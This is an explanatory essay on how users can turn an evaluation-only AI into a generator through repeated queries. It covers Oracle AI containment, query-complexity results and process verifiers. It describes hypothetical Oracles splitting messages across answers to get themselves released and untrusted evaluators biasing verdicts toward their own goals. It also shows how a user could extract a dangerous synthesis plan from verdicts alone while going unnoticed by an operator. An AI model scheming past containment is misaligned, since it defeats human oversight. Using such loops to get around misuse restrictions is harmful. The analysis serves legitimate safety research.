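# When an evaluation-only AI becomes a generator under repeated user search

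## What an evaluation-only AI is and why anyone would build one

An evaluation-only AI judges work but does not produce it. A user submits a draft, such as an essay, a computer program, a proof or a laboratory plan, and the AI returns an opinion of it without rewriting it. Developers can impose this restriction through instructions, training, or an output channel too narrow for a long text. Their reasons range from preventing students from cheating to containing an AI far more intelligent than its makers.

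A weakness of this arrangement is that a user can revise the draft in response to the AI's judgement and submit it again. After enough rounds, the user may have work that neither they nor their other tools could have produced alone, even though the AI wrote none of it.

### The terms, and one grant proposal

A researcher applying for a grant might well want a model that can criticise the proposal but not write it, because some funders limit the use of AI in applications. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which seven British bodies revised in June 2026, lets applicants use generative AI to improve their English, cut the word count, develop ideas and produce an abstract. It forbids them to generate an application, or sections of one, without human involvement. The US National Institutes of Health is stricter. It announced that it would not treat applications "substantially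 developed by AI", or applications with sections developed that way, as the applicants' original ideas (NIH, 2025).

The critic is an *evaluator*, a system that receives a draft and returns a judgement of it. A *generator* is a system or procedure that produces drafts meeting a stated goal, here a fundable proposal. A generator need not be a single machine, so a researcher, a critic and a habit of revising may together amount to one. The researcher submits a draft, reads the judgement, revises the draft and submits it again. This cycle is the *search loop*, and one submission together with its answer is a *query*. The *proposal source* is whatever writes the drafts. Here it is the researcher, but it could also be an unrestricted weaker model or a program that makes random changes to earlier drafts.

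An evaluator can answer in six *feedback formats*, which vary greatly in how much information they can convey. The table shows each format for a proposal of 200 sentences.

| Feedback format | What the researcher might read | Number of possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail verdict | Not fundable | 2 |
| Score | 6 out of 10 | 10 |
| Comparison | The new version beats the old one | 2 |
| Place of an error | The fault lies in sentence 114 | 200 |
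| Correction | Sentence 114 should give a sample of 60, not 16 | As many as there are replacement sentences |
| Rewrite | A new proposal | As many as there are proposals |

A standard way to compare such answers is to count bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The verdict and the comparison carry at most one bit each, the score at most 3.3 bits, and the location of an error at most 7.6. An answer carries less information when the researcher can partly predict it, and none when the researcher already knew that the proposal would fail and is told so.

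An evaluation-only AI can't return rewrites, because a system that does is already a generator. Corrections are harder to classify. A model that supplies the right sample size has written only two digits of the proposal, which seems harmless, but a model that corrects all 200 sentences one by one has written the proposal. Ordinary written criticism doesn't fit a single category either, since a comment that the budget fails to justify a second assistant shows where the fault is and suggests part of the fix.

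### Whom the restriction guards against

People restrict a model to evaluation for three quite different reasons, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One reason to build an evaluation-only AI is to protect authorship. The funders want the ideas in an application to be the applicant's own, and teachers want the same of an essay. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a working tool, Writor, that gives student writers feedback without supplying text to copy. In these cases the user usually supports the restriction, or has at least accepted it. If it fails, it fails only partly, because the words are still the user's, though the judgement behind choosing them may not be.

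Another reason to build an evaluation-only AI is to withhold a dangerous skill from users who might misuse it. Some requests in biology or computer security are *dual-use*, meaning the same answer can help with both defence and attack. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) observe that a model can often answer such requests safely at a high level, but that a sufficiently detailed or actionable answer would help a malicious user. They propose that training focus more on whether the model's output is safe and less on guessing what the user intends. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for instructions on lighting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model took the request to be benign and complied in full. GPT-5, after the new training, explained why it could not fully comply and pointed to the appropriate manuals. Neither model was evaluation-only, but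 a model that judges whether a plan works without supplying one applies the same idea more strictly.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such a limit can separate good users from bad ones. It begins with a demonstration in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy, but listed such tactics when the user claimed to be the target and wanted to prepare. The paper then models the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can read the AI's advice. If the advice is always good enough for the defender to work out her best strategy, an attacker who has at least as much computing power and can solve systems of linear equations can work out his best strategy too. From her strategy, he can tell which of his moves are best replies to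 it, and in almost all such games he can find the right mixture of those moves by solving a set of linear equations. Without the advice, he would face a much harder computation.

A verdict on a draft is advice in this sense. An evaluator that reliably reports whether a lock resists picking helps both locksmiths and burglars. The theorem concerns maximal help, though, and less help can favour one side. In another of their games, which has four equally likely hidden states, an AI that identifies two of the states and stays vague about the other two raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, whereas identifying every state leaves it at 1/2. So a designer who knows who benefits from which answers can sometimes favour one side by choosing what the AI reveals. All of these games are played once, but a search loop relies on repeated queries. Mattsson and colleagues leave repeated interaction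 to later work, including cases where attackers query more often than defenders.

The remaining reason is to limit what an untrusted AI can output. The AI may have acquired goals that its developers never intended, and any long text it writes could contain manipulation, hidden instructions or a subtly sabotaged design. Restricting it to a one-word verdict leaves little room for any of these.

Withholding a skill guards against the user, while limiting an untrusted AI guards against the AI itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is, because the countermeasures differ so much. They propose countering misuse by vetting users, watching for suspicious requests and restricting access to dangerous capabilities. For misalignment, they propose better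 oversight in training, backed by security measures that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. They also recognize mixed cases, such as a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it.

Evidence for one kind of safety is therefore not evidence for the other. The work of LawZero, a non-profit developing a system called Scientist AI, is a clear example. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It excludes deliberate human misuse from its argument, as does LawZero's public announcement of the result, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *The Scientist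 AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) accepts that people could misuse the system and concludes that access to it will need restriction and regulation, with a filter for queries whose answers would probably cause significant harm.

Guarding against the AI and guarding against its users can conflict. Honest, accurate verdicts are desirable when the worry is the AI, but they also make the evaluator more useful to a malicious user. A chemist with bad intentions gets more from a critic that is always right about whether a synthesis will work than from one that often errs. Evidence that a model resists misuse also doesn't show that the model itself can be trusted. If testers try to extract a dangerous recipe through verdicts alone and give up, they have learned something about what users can do with that model, but nothing about whether it biases its verdicts towards drafts that suit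 some purpose of its own.

### Oracle AI and the list of safe answers

The idea of making an AI safe by restricting its answers comes from the literature on *Oracle AI*, a proposed advanced AI that acts only by answering questions. (In complexity theory, an "oracle" is any black box that answers queries, and it need not be intelligent.) An evaluator is in effect an Oracle that only answers how good a given draft is.

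*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines methods of controlling an Oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. One method limits the Oracle's replies to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", but the paper notes that a questioner can break a complex question into a series of simple ones. This weakens the limit, because a single reply has three possible values while a series of twenty has 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion.

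An AI restricted to answering questions can still affect the world. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of routes to superhuman AI, treats a question-answering system that interacts with a persisting world as an agent whose actions are text. The survey adds that even a system whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors has an implicit incentive to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) starts from a related problem with prediction, which is that an oracle's output, once somebody acts on it, becomes one of the causes of the events it describes. This happens in every round of a search loop, because each judgement helps to cause the next draft.

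*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines the throttle more exactly, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Its Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and aims only to maximise its reward. At least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward, so an Oracle free to choose any output will choose that one. The paper's *low-bandwidth Oracle* must instead pick its answer from a list L that the designers have checked for dangerous outputs. One way to construct L is to estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no".

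The guarantee covers one answer at a time. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that L may be safe while L × L, the set of all pairs of answers from L, is not. Suppose the designers are confident that no 5-bit message can do harm, so L has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 members, but they want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. Since 1,024 = 2<sup>10</sup>, they might get the first 5 bits from one Oracle and the last 5 from another, then join the halves. But the designers were confident only about the 32 short messages. The joined halves can form any of 1,024 longer messages, and one of those might get the Oracles released. Each Oracle can deliver its half, which looks harmless by itself, and both collect the reward.

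A single Oracle that answers twice could also split a message across its answers if it cared about the total reward for both. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to be *episodic*. The Oracle must care only about the reward for its next output, which it receives before the episode ends, and not about the state of the world many questions later. It then has no reason to plant the first half of a message whose second half would earn it a reward in a later episode. With several Oracles, they add that users should check the first answer, reward that Oracle and terminate it before starting the next one, so the best questions are those that break down into small parts users can verify separately.

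Both safeguards address the AI's motives, but they don't stop a user from keeping notes. Even if the evaluator treats each submission as its only one, the researcher with the grant proposal remembers the earlier verdicts and can combine them. With n answers from a list of size |L|, there are |L|<sup>n</sup> possible sequences, whether the AI or the user combines them. The advice to verify each part before going on to the next may even help a user whom the restriction is meant to stop, because problems that split into separately checkable parts are among the easiest to solve by trial and revision.

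A narrow answer can also be very valuable if someone else has written the options. Armstrong (2019), *Contest*, which calls for good questions to put to an Oracle, gives the example of a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The low-bandwidth Oracle names one team, and the funder supports both that team and another picked at random. The Oracle is rewarded if the funder judges a year later that its choice did better. Naming one project in a million takes about 20 bits, equivalent to twenty yes-or-no answers. The Oracle designs none of the projects, but if a random program had generated the million proposals, nearly everything that made the winner worth funding would have come from the selection.

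The power of a search loop depends on both the proposal source and the evaluator, so a statement of the problem must include both. Let X be the set of possible drafts, G the subset of X that meets the user's goal, and A the set of answers that the feedback format permits. In round t, the proposal source uses the earlier drafts x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub> and their answers a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub> to write a draft x<sub>t</sub>. The evaluator then returns an answer a<sub>t</sub> from A. (For a comparison, it judges x<sub>t</sub> against an earlier draft.) The *query complexity* of the search is the smallest n for which the loop reaches a draft in G within n queries with some fixed probability, say 90 per cent. A researcher with a deadline next week can easily make ten queries, and a program can easily make ten thousand, but neither can make 2<sup>100</sup>. An operator may also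 cap the number of queries. Given a proposal source and a feedback format, how many queries does the loop need to produce a draft in G, and when is that number feasible?

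## How many queries it takes with verdicts, scores and comparisons

Two feedback formats that each allow only two answers can differ more than a hundred-trillion-fold in the number of queries they require. Suppose, for example, that exactly one draft is acceptable, a 12-letter string available to the evaluator but unknown to the user. Each letter can be any of 26, so there are 26<sup>12</sup>, or about 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup>, possible drafts. All are equally likely as far as the user can tell, so identifying the right one takes log<sub>2</sub>(26<sup>12</sup>), or about 56.4, bits of information.

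### One hidden string and three kinds of answer

A pass/fail evaluator passes only the right string. Each failure rules out one string and leaves the rest equally likely, so the user can do no better than try them one by one, in any order, without repeats. On average this takes about half of the strings, or 4.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> queries. At a million queries a second, that would take about 1,500 years.

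Now let the evaluator return a score instead, namely the number of positions that hold the right letter. Suppose the string happens to be LABORATORIES. The user can find it one letter at a time:

1. Submit AAAAAAAAAAAA. The score is 2, because the string contains two As.
2. Change the first letter to B, then C, then D, and so on until the score changes. At L it rises to 3, so the first letter is L.
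3. Change the second letter from A to B. The score falls to 2, so A was right. Put it back.
4. Change the third letter from A to B. The score rises to 4, so the third letter is B.
5. Treat the other nine positions in the same way.

This takes 126 queries. No position needs more than 24 changes, because if the score stays the same for every letter from B to Y, only Z remains. Counting the opening draft and a possible last query to submit the finished string, the search takes at most 290 queries. For a random string, it averages about 150.

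The search depended only on whether the score rose, fell or stayed the same, so an evaluator that only compares two drafts works just as well. The user submits the current draft and a version with one letter changed, and the evaluator reports which has more correct letters, or that they tie. This takes at most 12 × 24 = 288 comparisons.

The string is still easy to find if the evaluator doesn't report ties and answers only "better" or "not better". "Not better" could mean that the old letter was right or that both letters were wrong, so the user may have to try all 25 alternatives in a position, keeping the old letter if none is better. That raises the maximum to 300 queries.

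### What the information bound leaves out

A counting argument gives the minimum number of queries for any feedback format. If each answer has k possible values, q answers can form at most k<sup>q</sup> sequences, so they can distinguish at most k<sup>q</sup> strings. To single out one of 26<sup>12</sup> strings, the user needs k<sup>q</sup> to be at least 26<sup>12</sup>, so q must be at least 56.4 / log<sub>2</sub> k. The score can take 13 values, from 0 to 12, and log<sub>2</sub> 13 is about 3.7. The user therefore needs at least 56.4 / 3.7, or about 15.2, which rounds up to 16 answers.

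*Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2003) proves a version of this bound for the average number of queries. It assumes a finite set S of drafts, each of which is the unique best draft for some problem in the class, and at most k possible answers to a query. Every search method then needs an average of at least ⌈log<sub>k</sub> |S|⌉ − 1 queries on the hardest problem in the class, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the score on 12 letters, the bound is 15 queries.

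The table sets the worst-case version of the bound beside the searches described above.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Minimum from the bound | Most queries the search needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 2 | 1 | 57 | 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Comparison, ties not reported | 2 | 1 | 57 | 300 |
| Comparison, ties reported | 3 | 1.6 | 36 | 288 |
| Number of right letters | 13 | 3.7 | 16 | 290 |

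For pass/fail verdicts, the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. It counts each verdict as a full bit, but the first string the user submits has one chance in 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> of passing, so its verdict carries about 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> bits on average. If the user could ask any yes-or-no question, 57 answers would be enough, because they could ask whether the target string is in the first half of an alphabetical list of all the candidates, discard the wrong half, and repeat. But an evaluator that only passes or fails whole drafts can only tell the user whether the submitted string is the target, and the answer is almost certain to be no.

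Like a pass/fail verdict, a comparison that doesn't report ties has only two possible answers, yet the search succeeds within 300 queries. A verdict fails every wrong draft, but a comparison ranks a draft with five correct letters above one with four, so the user can make progress long before any draft is acceptable.

More grades don't help unless the grades of wrong drafts depend on the target. Droste and colleagues give an example called a "trap", in which drafts are strings of n zeros and ones. Each draft's score is the number of ones it contains, except that the target scores 2n. Until the target is found, the scores only rule out drafts already tried. Finding it therefore takes an average of (2<sup>n</sup> + 1)/2 queries, the same as with pass/fail verdicts. In the letter puzzle, the equivalent would be an evaluator that marked each wrong draft by how many Es it contained.

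A score can also reveal far more than its maker intended. In *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, Doerr (2018) discusses a score called BinaryValue, in which a match in the first position is worth 1 point, in the second 2, in the third 4, and so on. Each total corresponds to exactly one set of matching positions, so if the target consists of zeros and ones, a single score reveals all of it and the user can submit it as the second query. If the target is 12 letters long, the user could submit 25 drafts, from AAAAAAAAAAAA to YYYYYYYYYYYY, read off where each letter belongs, and submit the answer as the 26th query.

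If the evaluator ranks the drafts but withholds their BinaryValue scores, the user needs more than n − 1 queries instead of two. Withholding scores makes much less difference when the score is a plain count of correct positions. Doerr reports that rankings and exact scores then both require on the order of n / log n queries. Hiding the scores therefore slows a search greatly only if they give the user much more information than the ranking does.

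### Mastermind and the value of bad drafts

Finding a string from the number of correct positions in each guess is a version of the board game Mastermind. In the original game, the hidden code has four pegs in six colours, and the player also learns how many pegs have the right colour in the wrong place. *Learning Multiple Secrets in Mastermind* (2024) recounts that Donald Knuth showed five guesses always suffice. Mathematicians have since studied longer codes with more colours, and their results show how much the letter-by-letter search can be improved.

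In one improved strategy, the user first submits 25 drafts that each repeat a single letter, from A to Y, and so learns how often each letter occurs. A string of 12 letters leaves at least 14 letters unused, and any of these can serve as a blank. To find an M, the user submits a draft with M in the first six positions and the blank in the other six. The score shows how many Ms are in the first half, and the user keeps halving until one M is located. Each of the 12 letters takes at most four such queries, so the total is at most 25 + 48 + 1 = 74. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson and Su, 2020) quotes a tighter formula found by Gerold Jäger and Marcin Peczarski, which gives 63 for 12 positions and 26 letters.

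That is still well above the information bound of 16 queries. A score could in principle carry 3.7 bits, but the first carries only about 1.3, because a user who knows nothing about the string gets no letters right about 62 per cent of the time and one letter right about 30 per cent of the time. To learn more from later queries, the user must use the early answers to write drafts whose scores are harder to predict. Martinsson and Su compare this difficulty to a bootstrapping paradox.

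When the hidden answer is a string of zeros and ones, the user can choose every test in advance. In 1963 the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi, in *On Two Problems of Information Theory*, asked how many test strings chosen this way would identify a hidden string of n digits if the user learned how many digits each test had right. For five digits, the four tests 11111, 11100, 01010 and 01101 are enough. For large n, they proved that a list that always works needs at least about 2n / log<sub>2</sub> n tests. About that many random tests will identify the hidden string with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. For 1,000 digits, the formula gives roughly 200 tests, compared with about 1,000 if the user checks one digit at a time.

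Almost every random test in that list has about half its digits right, no better than a guess. The user collects scores for 200 bad drafts and then calculates the good one from them, without ever improving a draft step by step. An operator watching for steadily improving submissions would see nothing unusual.

Chvátal's *Mastermind* (1983) extended the analysis to k letters. When n is large enough and k is less than n<sup>1−ε</sup> for some fixed positive ε, a fixed list of at most (6 + ε)(n log k) / (log n − log k) tests can tell every pair of strings apart. The theorem requires far fewer letters than positions, so it doesn't cover 12 positions and 26 letters. *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (2012) proves that when the number of letters grows in proportion to the number of positions, a fixed list needs on the order of n log n tests, while a user who reads each answer before writing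 the next draft needs at most on the order of n log log n. Martinsson and Su reduced the latter bound to order n when k equals n. They combined their method with earlier work to show that, for every n and k, the expected number of queries on the hardest string is proportional to (n log k) / log n + k.

These results count only queries, and the user's own computation can be much harder. Martinsson and Su cite proofs that merely deciding whether any string fits a given list of guesses and scores is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. Droste and colleagues describe a more extreme gap. To find the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people, a user can submit every pair, learn exactly who knows whom, compute the answer alone, and submit it. This takes n(n − 1)/2 + 1 queries, but computing the answer is also NP-hard. A low query count therefore shows that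 the evaluator's responses contain enough information, though the user may still need a great deal of computing power to exploit it.

### How the same target can be easy or hopeless

Droste and colleagues define the *black-box complexity* of a class of problems as the smallest expected number of queries that any search method can guarantee on the hardest member of the class. The method may know the class, but it learns about the particular problem only from the evaluator's answers. Three scores for a hidden string of n zeros and ones show how widely this number can vary:

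- **Needle in a haystack** gives 1 to the target and 0 to everything else. Its black-box complexity is (2<sup>n</sup> + 1)/2.
- **LeadingOnes** counts the right digits before the first wrong one. Its black-box complexity is about n/2.
- **OneMax** counts all the right digits. Its black-box complexity lies between about n / log<sub>2</sub> n and 2n / log<sub>2</sub> n, according to the results that Doerr collects.

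At n = 1,000 these come to about 5 × 10<sup>300</sup> queries for the needle, 500 for LeadingOnes and between 100 and 200 for OneMax. LeadingOnes and OneMax have the same 1,001 possible scores, so the information bound is the same for both. LeadingOnes is slower because a user who has found the first 40 digits learns nothing about the 60th until all those in between are right. It still takes few queries because about half of the digits that the user fills in at random are right. (An evaluator that judges unfinished drafts gives similar feedback.) Doerr reports that the number of queries rises to the order of n log log n if the user doesn't know the sequence in which the evaluator checks the positions.

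These limits apply to every search method. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hill-climber, evolutionary algorithm or ant-colony optimiser can find the needle in less than exponential expected time. The best possible method can be much faster than the usual ones. For OneMax, most classic evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly mutate drafts and keep the better ones, take on the order of n log n queries. A restriction tested with an off-the-shelf search program may therefore look stronger than it is.

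### Interacting parts and local optima

Letter-by-letter search works because each correct letter adds to the score separately. If the evaluator instead divides the 12 letters into blocks and counts only the blocks that are entirely right, a single correct letter doesn't raise the score, so the user has to guess a whole block at once.

| Letters in a block | Number of blocks | Most queries, working block by block |
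|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | about 300 |
| 2 | 6 | about 4,100 |
| 3 | 4 | about 70,000 |
| 4 | 3 | about 1.4 million |
| 6 | 2 | about 620 million |
| 12 | 1 | about 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the size of the block, but doubling the number of blocks only doubles it. Droste and colleagues prove a similar result for strings of zeros and ones. If the evaluator rewards a string only when d particular digits are all correct, any method needs at least 2<sup>d−1</sup> + 1/2 queries on average. If the score adds up rewards for many such groups of at most d digits, which may overlap, some method needs on the order of 2<sup>d</sup> log n + n<sup>2</sup> queries, as long as no two groups require opposite values of the same digit. A search can therefore find a long draft in relatively few queries if only a few of the draft's parts interact at a time.

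A search can also get stuck at a *local optimum*, a draft that no small change improves although a better draft exists elsewhere. Suppose the evaluator reports the number of right letters in the 12-letter string, except that it reports 0 when 9, 10 or 11 are right. A user who accepts only improvements will get to 8 and stop, because the next right letter sends the score to 0.

A user who takes notes can get past this. They find the first letter as before, write it down, and replace it with a wrong letter before moving on to the second. The draft on the screen never has many right letters, so the score stays accurate, and after about 300 queries the user assembles the string from the notes. Doerr reports the same contrast for *jump functions*, which blank out the OneMax score near the target and near its exact opposite. A simple evolutionary algorithm needs on the order of n<sup>ℓ+1</sup>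 queries to cross a gap of ℓ digits. The best method needs at most about 2n / log<sub>2</sub> n for almost any gap up to nearly half the length of the string, which is the same order as with no gap.

The trick depends on the visible scores leading to the hidden target. Thomas Jansen proposed a version, also in Doerr's survey, in which the acceptable draft can be anywhere within a certain distance of the peak the scores lead to. If the draft has 100 digits and differs from that peak in at most three, there are 166,751 candidates. No method does better than trying them one by one, which takes 83,376 queries on average.

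Even a score without local optima can be hard to climb. Droste and colleagues construct scores for which every draft except the best can be improved by changing one digit, but the improvements follow a winding path that can be exponentially long, and a search can't be expected to find a shortcut. Such a path needs a very large number of different score values. If the score has only b possible values and a better neighbour always exists, simple hill-climbing takes at most on the order of n × b queries, because the score can rise only b − 1 times. A mark out of ten would then be easy to climb, but one small edit probably couldn't always raise such a coarse mark.

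### Why no search method works for every evaluator

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. They assume finite sets of drafts and scores, weight every function from drafts to scores equally, and don't count repeated submissions as queries. Under these assumptions, the scores have the same distribution for every method after any given number of queries. On average, deliberately moving to worse drafts finds good ones as quickly as moving to better drafts, and neither is faster than submitting drafts at random.

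The result comes from averaging over every possible way to assign scores. In the letter puzzle, there are 13 to the power of 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways to assign scores from 0 to 12 to the strings. In almost all of them, a string's score is unrelated to the scores of similar strings, so earlier answers don't help in choosing what to try next. Only about 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> of these assignments count correct letters, one for each possible target.

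Search loops can work against an AI evaluator because its judgements follow a pattern that the loop can exploit. Wolpert and Macready explain the practical success of search by how well a method matches the problems it is applied to. The same pattern is largely what makes the evaluator useful to honest users, since nobody would use a critic that gave unrelated marks to two grant proposals differing by a comma.

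### Improving a draft through unreliable comparisons

Many drafts contain quantities the user can adjust gradually, such as doses, temperatures or budget lines, and an evaluator may misjudge which of two versions is better. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) analyses this situation. One of its examples is fitting a hearing aid by asking the patient whether each new setting is better or worse.

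Their theorems assume that the draft consists of n numbers and that its cost, which the user wants to minimise, is a *strongly convex* function with *Lipschitz gradients*. Roughly, the cost forms a smooth bowl that is never too flat or too sharply curved, with a single lowest point and no other local optima to get stuck in. The evaluator compares two settings and is right more than half the time. The parameter κ describes how its reliability depends on the difference in cost. When κ = 1, the evaluator beats a coin toss by a fixed margin however close the two settings are. When κ = 2, the margin shrinks in proportion to the difference in cost, as happens when the evaluator scores each setting with normally distributed errors and compares the scores.

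For κ = 2, Jamieson and colleagues prove that with at least eight adjustable quantities and enough comparisons, no method can make the remaining error shrink faster than in proportion to √(n/T), where n is the number of quantities and T the number of comparisons. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of quantities at least doubles the comparisons needed for the same accuracy. For κ = 1, the error could in principle fall much faster, exponentially with T/n.

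The paper also gives a method that adjusts one number at a time, much like the letter-by-letter search. For κ = 2, its error is proportional to n√(n/T), apart from logarithmic factors. The error shrinks with more comparisons as fast as any method allows, but it grows faster with the number of quantities than the lower bound does.

Replacing the comparisons with noisy numerical scores would not improve the rate, since Jamieson and colleagues prove that the error still cannot fall faster than √(n/T). A noisy *gradient* is much more useful because it shows, in one query, how a small change in each number would affect the objective. With gradients the error can fall in proportion to 1/T, so cutting it to a tenth takes only ten times as many queries. Written criticism that indicates what to change and in which direction is closer to a gradient than to a score.

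### Which real drafts resemble the string

The string is unusually easy to search for because its parts count separately, the evaluator detects every improvement, and the user can list all the options for each part. A multiple-choice test has all these features if the examiner returns the total mark and permits retakes. A computer program scored by the number of tests it passes may come close if different tests depend on different functions. But one syntax error can cause every test to fail, and some bugs can be fixed only by changing several functions together.

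Guessing a password is a needle-in-a-haystack search, because a login page rejects a password with one wrong character just as it rejects any other wrong password. Searching for a proof is the same when the evaluator reports only whether the proof is valid, because a single false step makes it fail.

The grant proposal from earlier lies somewhere in between. Suppose a program offers 50 versions of each of its 200 sentences. If the sentences counted separately and a comparison could always detect the better version, 200 × 49 = 9,800 comparisons would find the best combination, which is feasible for a program but not for a researcher with a deadline. But the sentences depend on one another, because the budget has to match the staffing and the staffing has to match the work plan. If three sentences are convincing only when they agree, the program may have to try 50<sup>3</sup>, or 125,000, combinations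 of those three alone. A critic may also fail to distinguish two long proposals that differ in one sentence. The calculation also assumes that the 50 versions of each sentence include a good one, which depends on the proposal source.

How the evaluator reports its judgement can matter as much as the kind of draft. Droste and colleagues show this with the problem of finding the shortest routes from one place to all the others on a map. The user submits a complete set of routes as a branching tree. In the hard case, the only roads that exist are those in one tree, and a missing road counts as infinitely long. An evaluator that returns only the total length of the routes therefore returns infinity for every tree but one. With 10 places there are 10<sup>8</sup> trees, so the search takes about 50 million queries on average. If the evaluator instead returns the length of the route to each destination,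 17 queries are enough.

The chemist who wants to know whether a synthesis will work faces the same difference. Suppose the synthesis has six steps, each with ten possible sets of conditions, only one of which works. If the evaluator judges only the whole plan, the chemist has to search a million combinations, which takes about 500,000 queries on average. If it also reports how many steps would succeed, without saying which, the chemist needs at most 50.

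## What changes when the evaluator judges unfinished drafts

A pass/fail evaluator that judges only complete strings may take 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> queries to lead a user to the 12-letter string. If it also judges beginnings, 300 queries are enough, although each answer is still a plain yes or no. The user submits the first few letters, and the evaluator reports whether any ending could still make them right. Suppose again that the string is LABORATORIES:

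1. Submit A, then B, then C, and so on. The evaluator answers no until the user reaches L, on the twelfth query.
2. Submit LA. The answer is yes.
3. Submit LAA, which gets a no, and then LAB, which gets a yes.
4. Treat the other nine positions in the same way.

This takes 135 queries. As before, the user never has to test Z, so the maximum is 12 × 25 = 300. A random string takes about 162 on average.

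The evaluator's answers are more informative because they are harder for the user to predict. A random first letter has a 1 in 26 chance of passing, so the verdict on it carries about 0.24 bits on average, compared with 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> bits for the verdict on a complete string.

An evaluator that judges whether an unfinished draft can still lead to a correct one is a *process verifier*. Its advantage over an evaluator that judges only finished drafts grows quickly with the length of the draft. Suppose a chemist is planning a twelve-step synthesis and guesses each step correctly one time in ten. If the evaluator judges only whole plans, all twelve guesses must be right at once, which takes 10<sup>12</sup> tries on average. If it judges each step as the chemist adds it, the plan takes an average of ten tries per step, or 120 in total. At a thousand queries a second, the first search takes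 32 years and the second takes an eighth of a second.

Less frequent verdicts still help a great deal. If the evaluator judges the plan after every third step, a user can find a good one in about 4 × 10<sup>3</sup> = 4,000 tries. If it judges only at the halfway point and at the end, the search takes about two million tries, which is too many for a chemist typing by hand but easy for a program.

### Finding a solution by asking whether one exists

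The same method works on one of the central problems of computer science. *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Here is a formula with three variables:

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y or z) and (not y or not z)

Each bracket is a *clause*, and all four clauses must hold. Suppose an evaluator reports only whether a formula has a solution, without giving one. The user can find a solution by fixing one variable at a time:

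1. Submit the whole formula. The answer is yes.
2. Set x to false. The first clause now requires y to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the answer is no. The formula does have a solution, so x must be true.
3. Keep x true and set y to false. The only remaining requirement is that z be true, so the answer is yes.
4. Set z to false as well. The answer is no, so z must be true.

The solution is x true, y false and z true. The search took four questions, and a formula with n variables takes at most n + 1. With 300 variables, 301 questions are enough to find a solution among about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible assignments. Lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, *Computational Complexity Theory*, give a limit of 2n because their method includes a question about a variable's other value whenever the first gets a no, although that no already settles it.

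Computer scientists call this a *search-to-decision reduction* because it turns a method for deciding whether a solution exists into a method for finding one. It depends on *self-reducibility*. Fixing a variable in a SAT formula leaves a smaller SAT formula, so the same evaluator works at every step.

The reduction extends to a large family of problems. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The check must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Any problem in NP can be translated into any of the *NP-complete* problems, which include SAT. The Indian Institute of Science slides show that a user with an evaluator for one NP-complete problem can therefore translate the problem into a SAT formula, fix the variables one by one, and translate each smaller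 formula back into a question the evaluator can answer.

For some problems, the evaluator can answer questions about smaller versions of the problem without any translation. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in his Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose an evaluator gives only a yes or no answer on whether a network contains such a group. If the answer is yes, the user can remove one person and ask again. That person stays out if the answer is still yes and goes back in if it is no. After the user has tried everyone once, exactly 300 people remain, and they are all friends.

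### Why checking a finished solution helps so much less

A person checking a finished solution to a SAT formula only has to substitute the values and read through the clauses. An evaluator judging whether an unfinished solution can still succeed has to determine whether any way of filling in the remaining variables satisfies the formula. With 300 variables and one of them fixed, there are 2<sup>299</sup> ways to fill in the rest, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always gives the right answer.

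An AI that could answer such questions quickly and reliably could therefore already solve the problem. If it were forbidden to write out solutions, the user could still find one by asking only n + 1 questions. An evaluator that only checks finished assignments gives the user almost no help, since the user can do the same check by hand.

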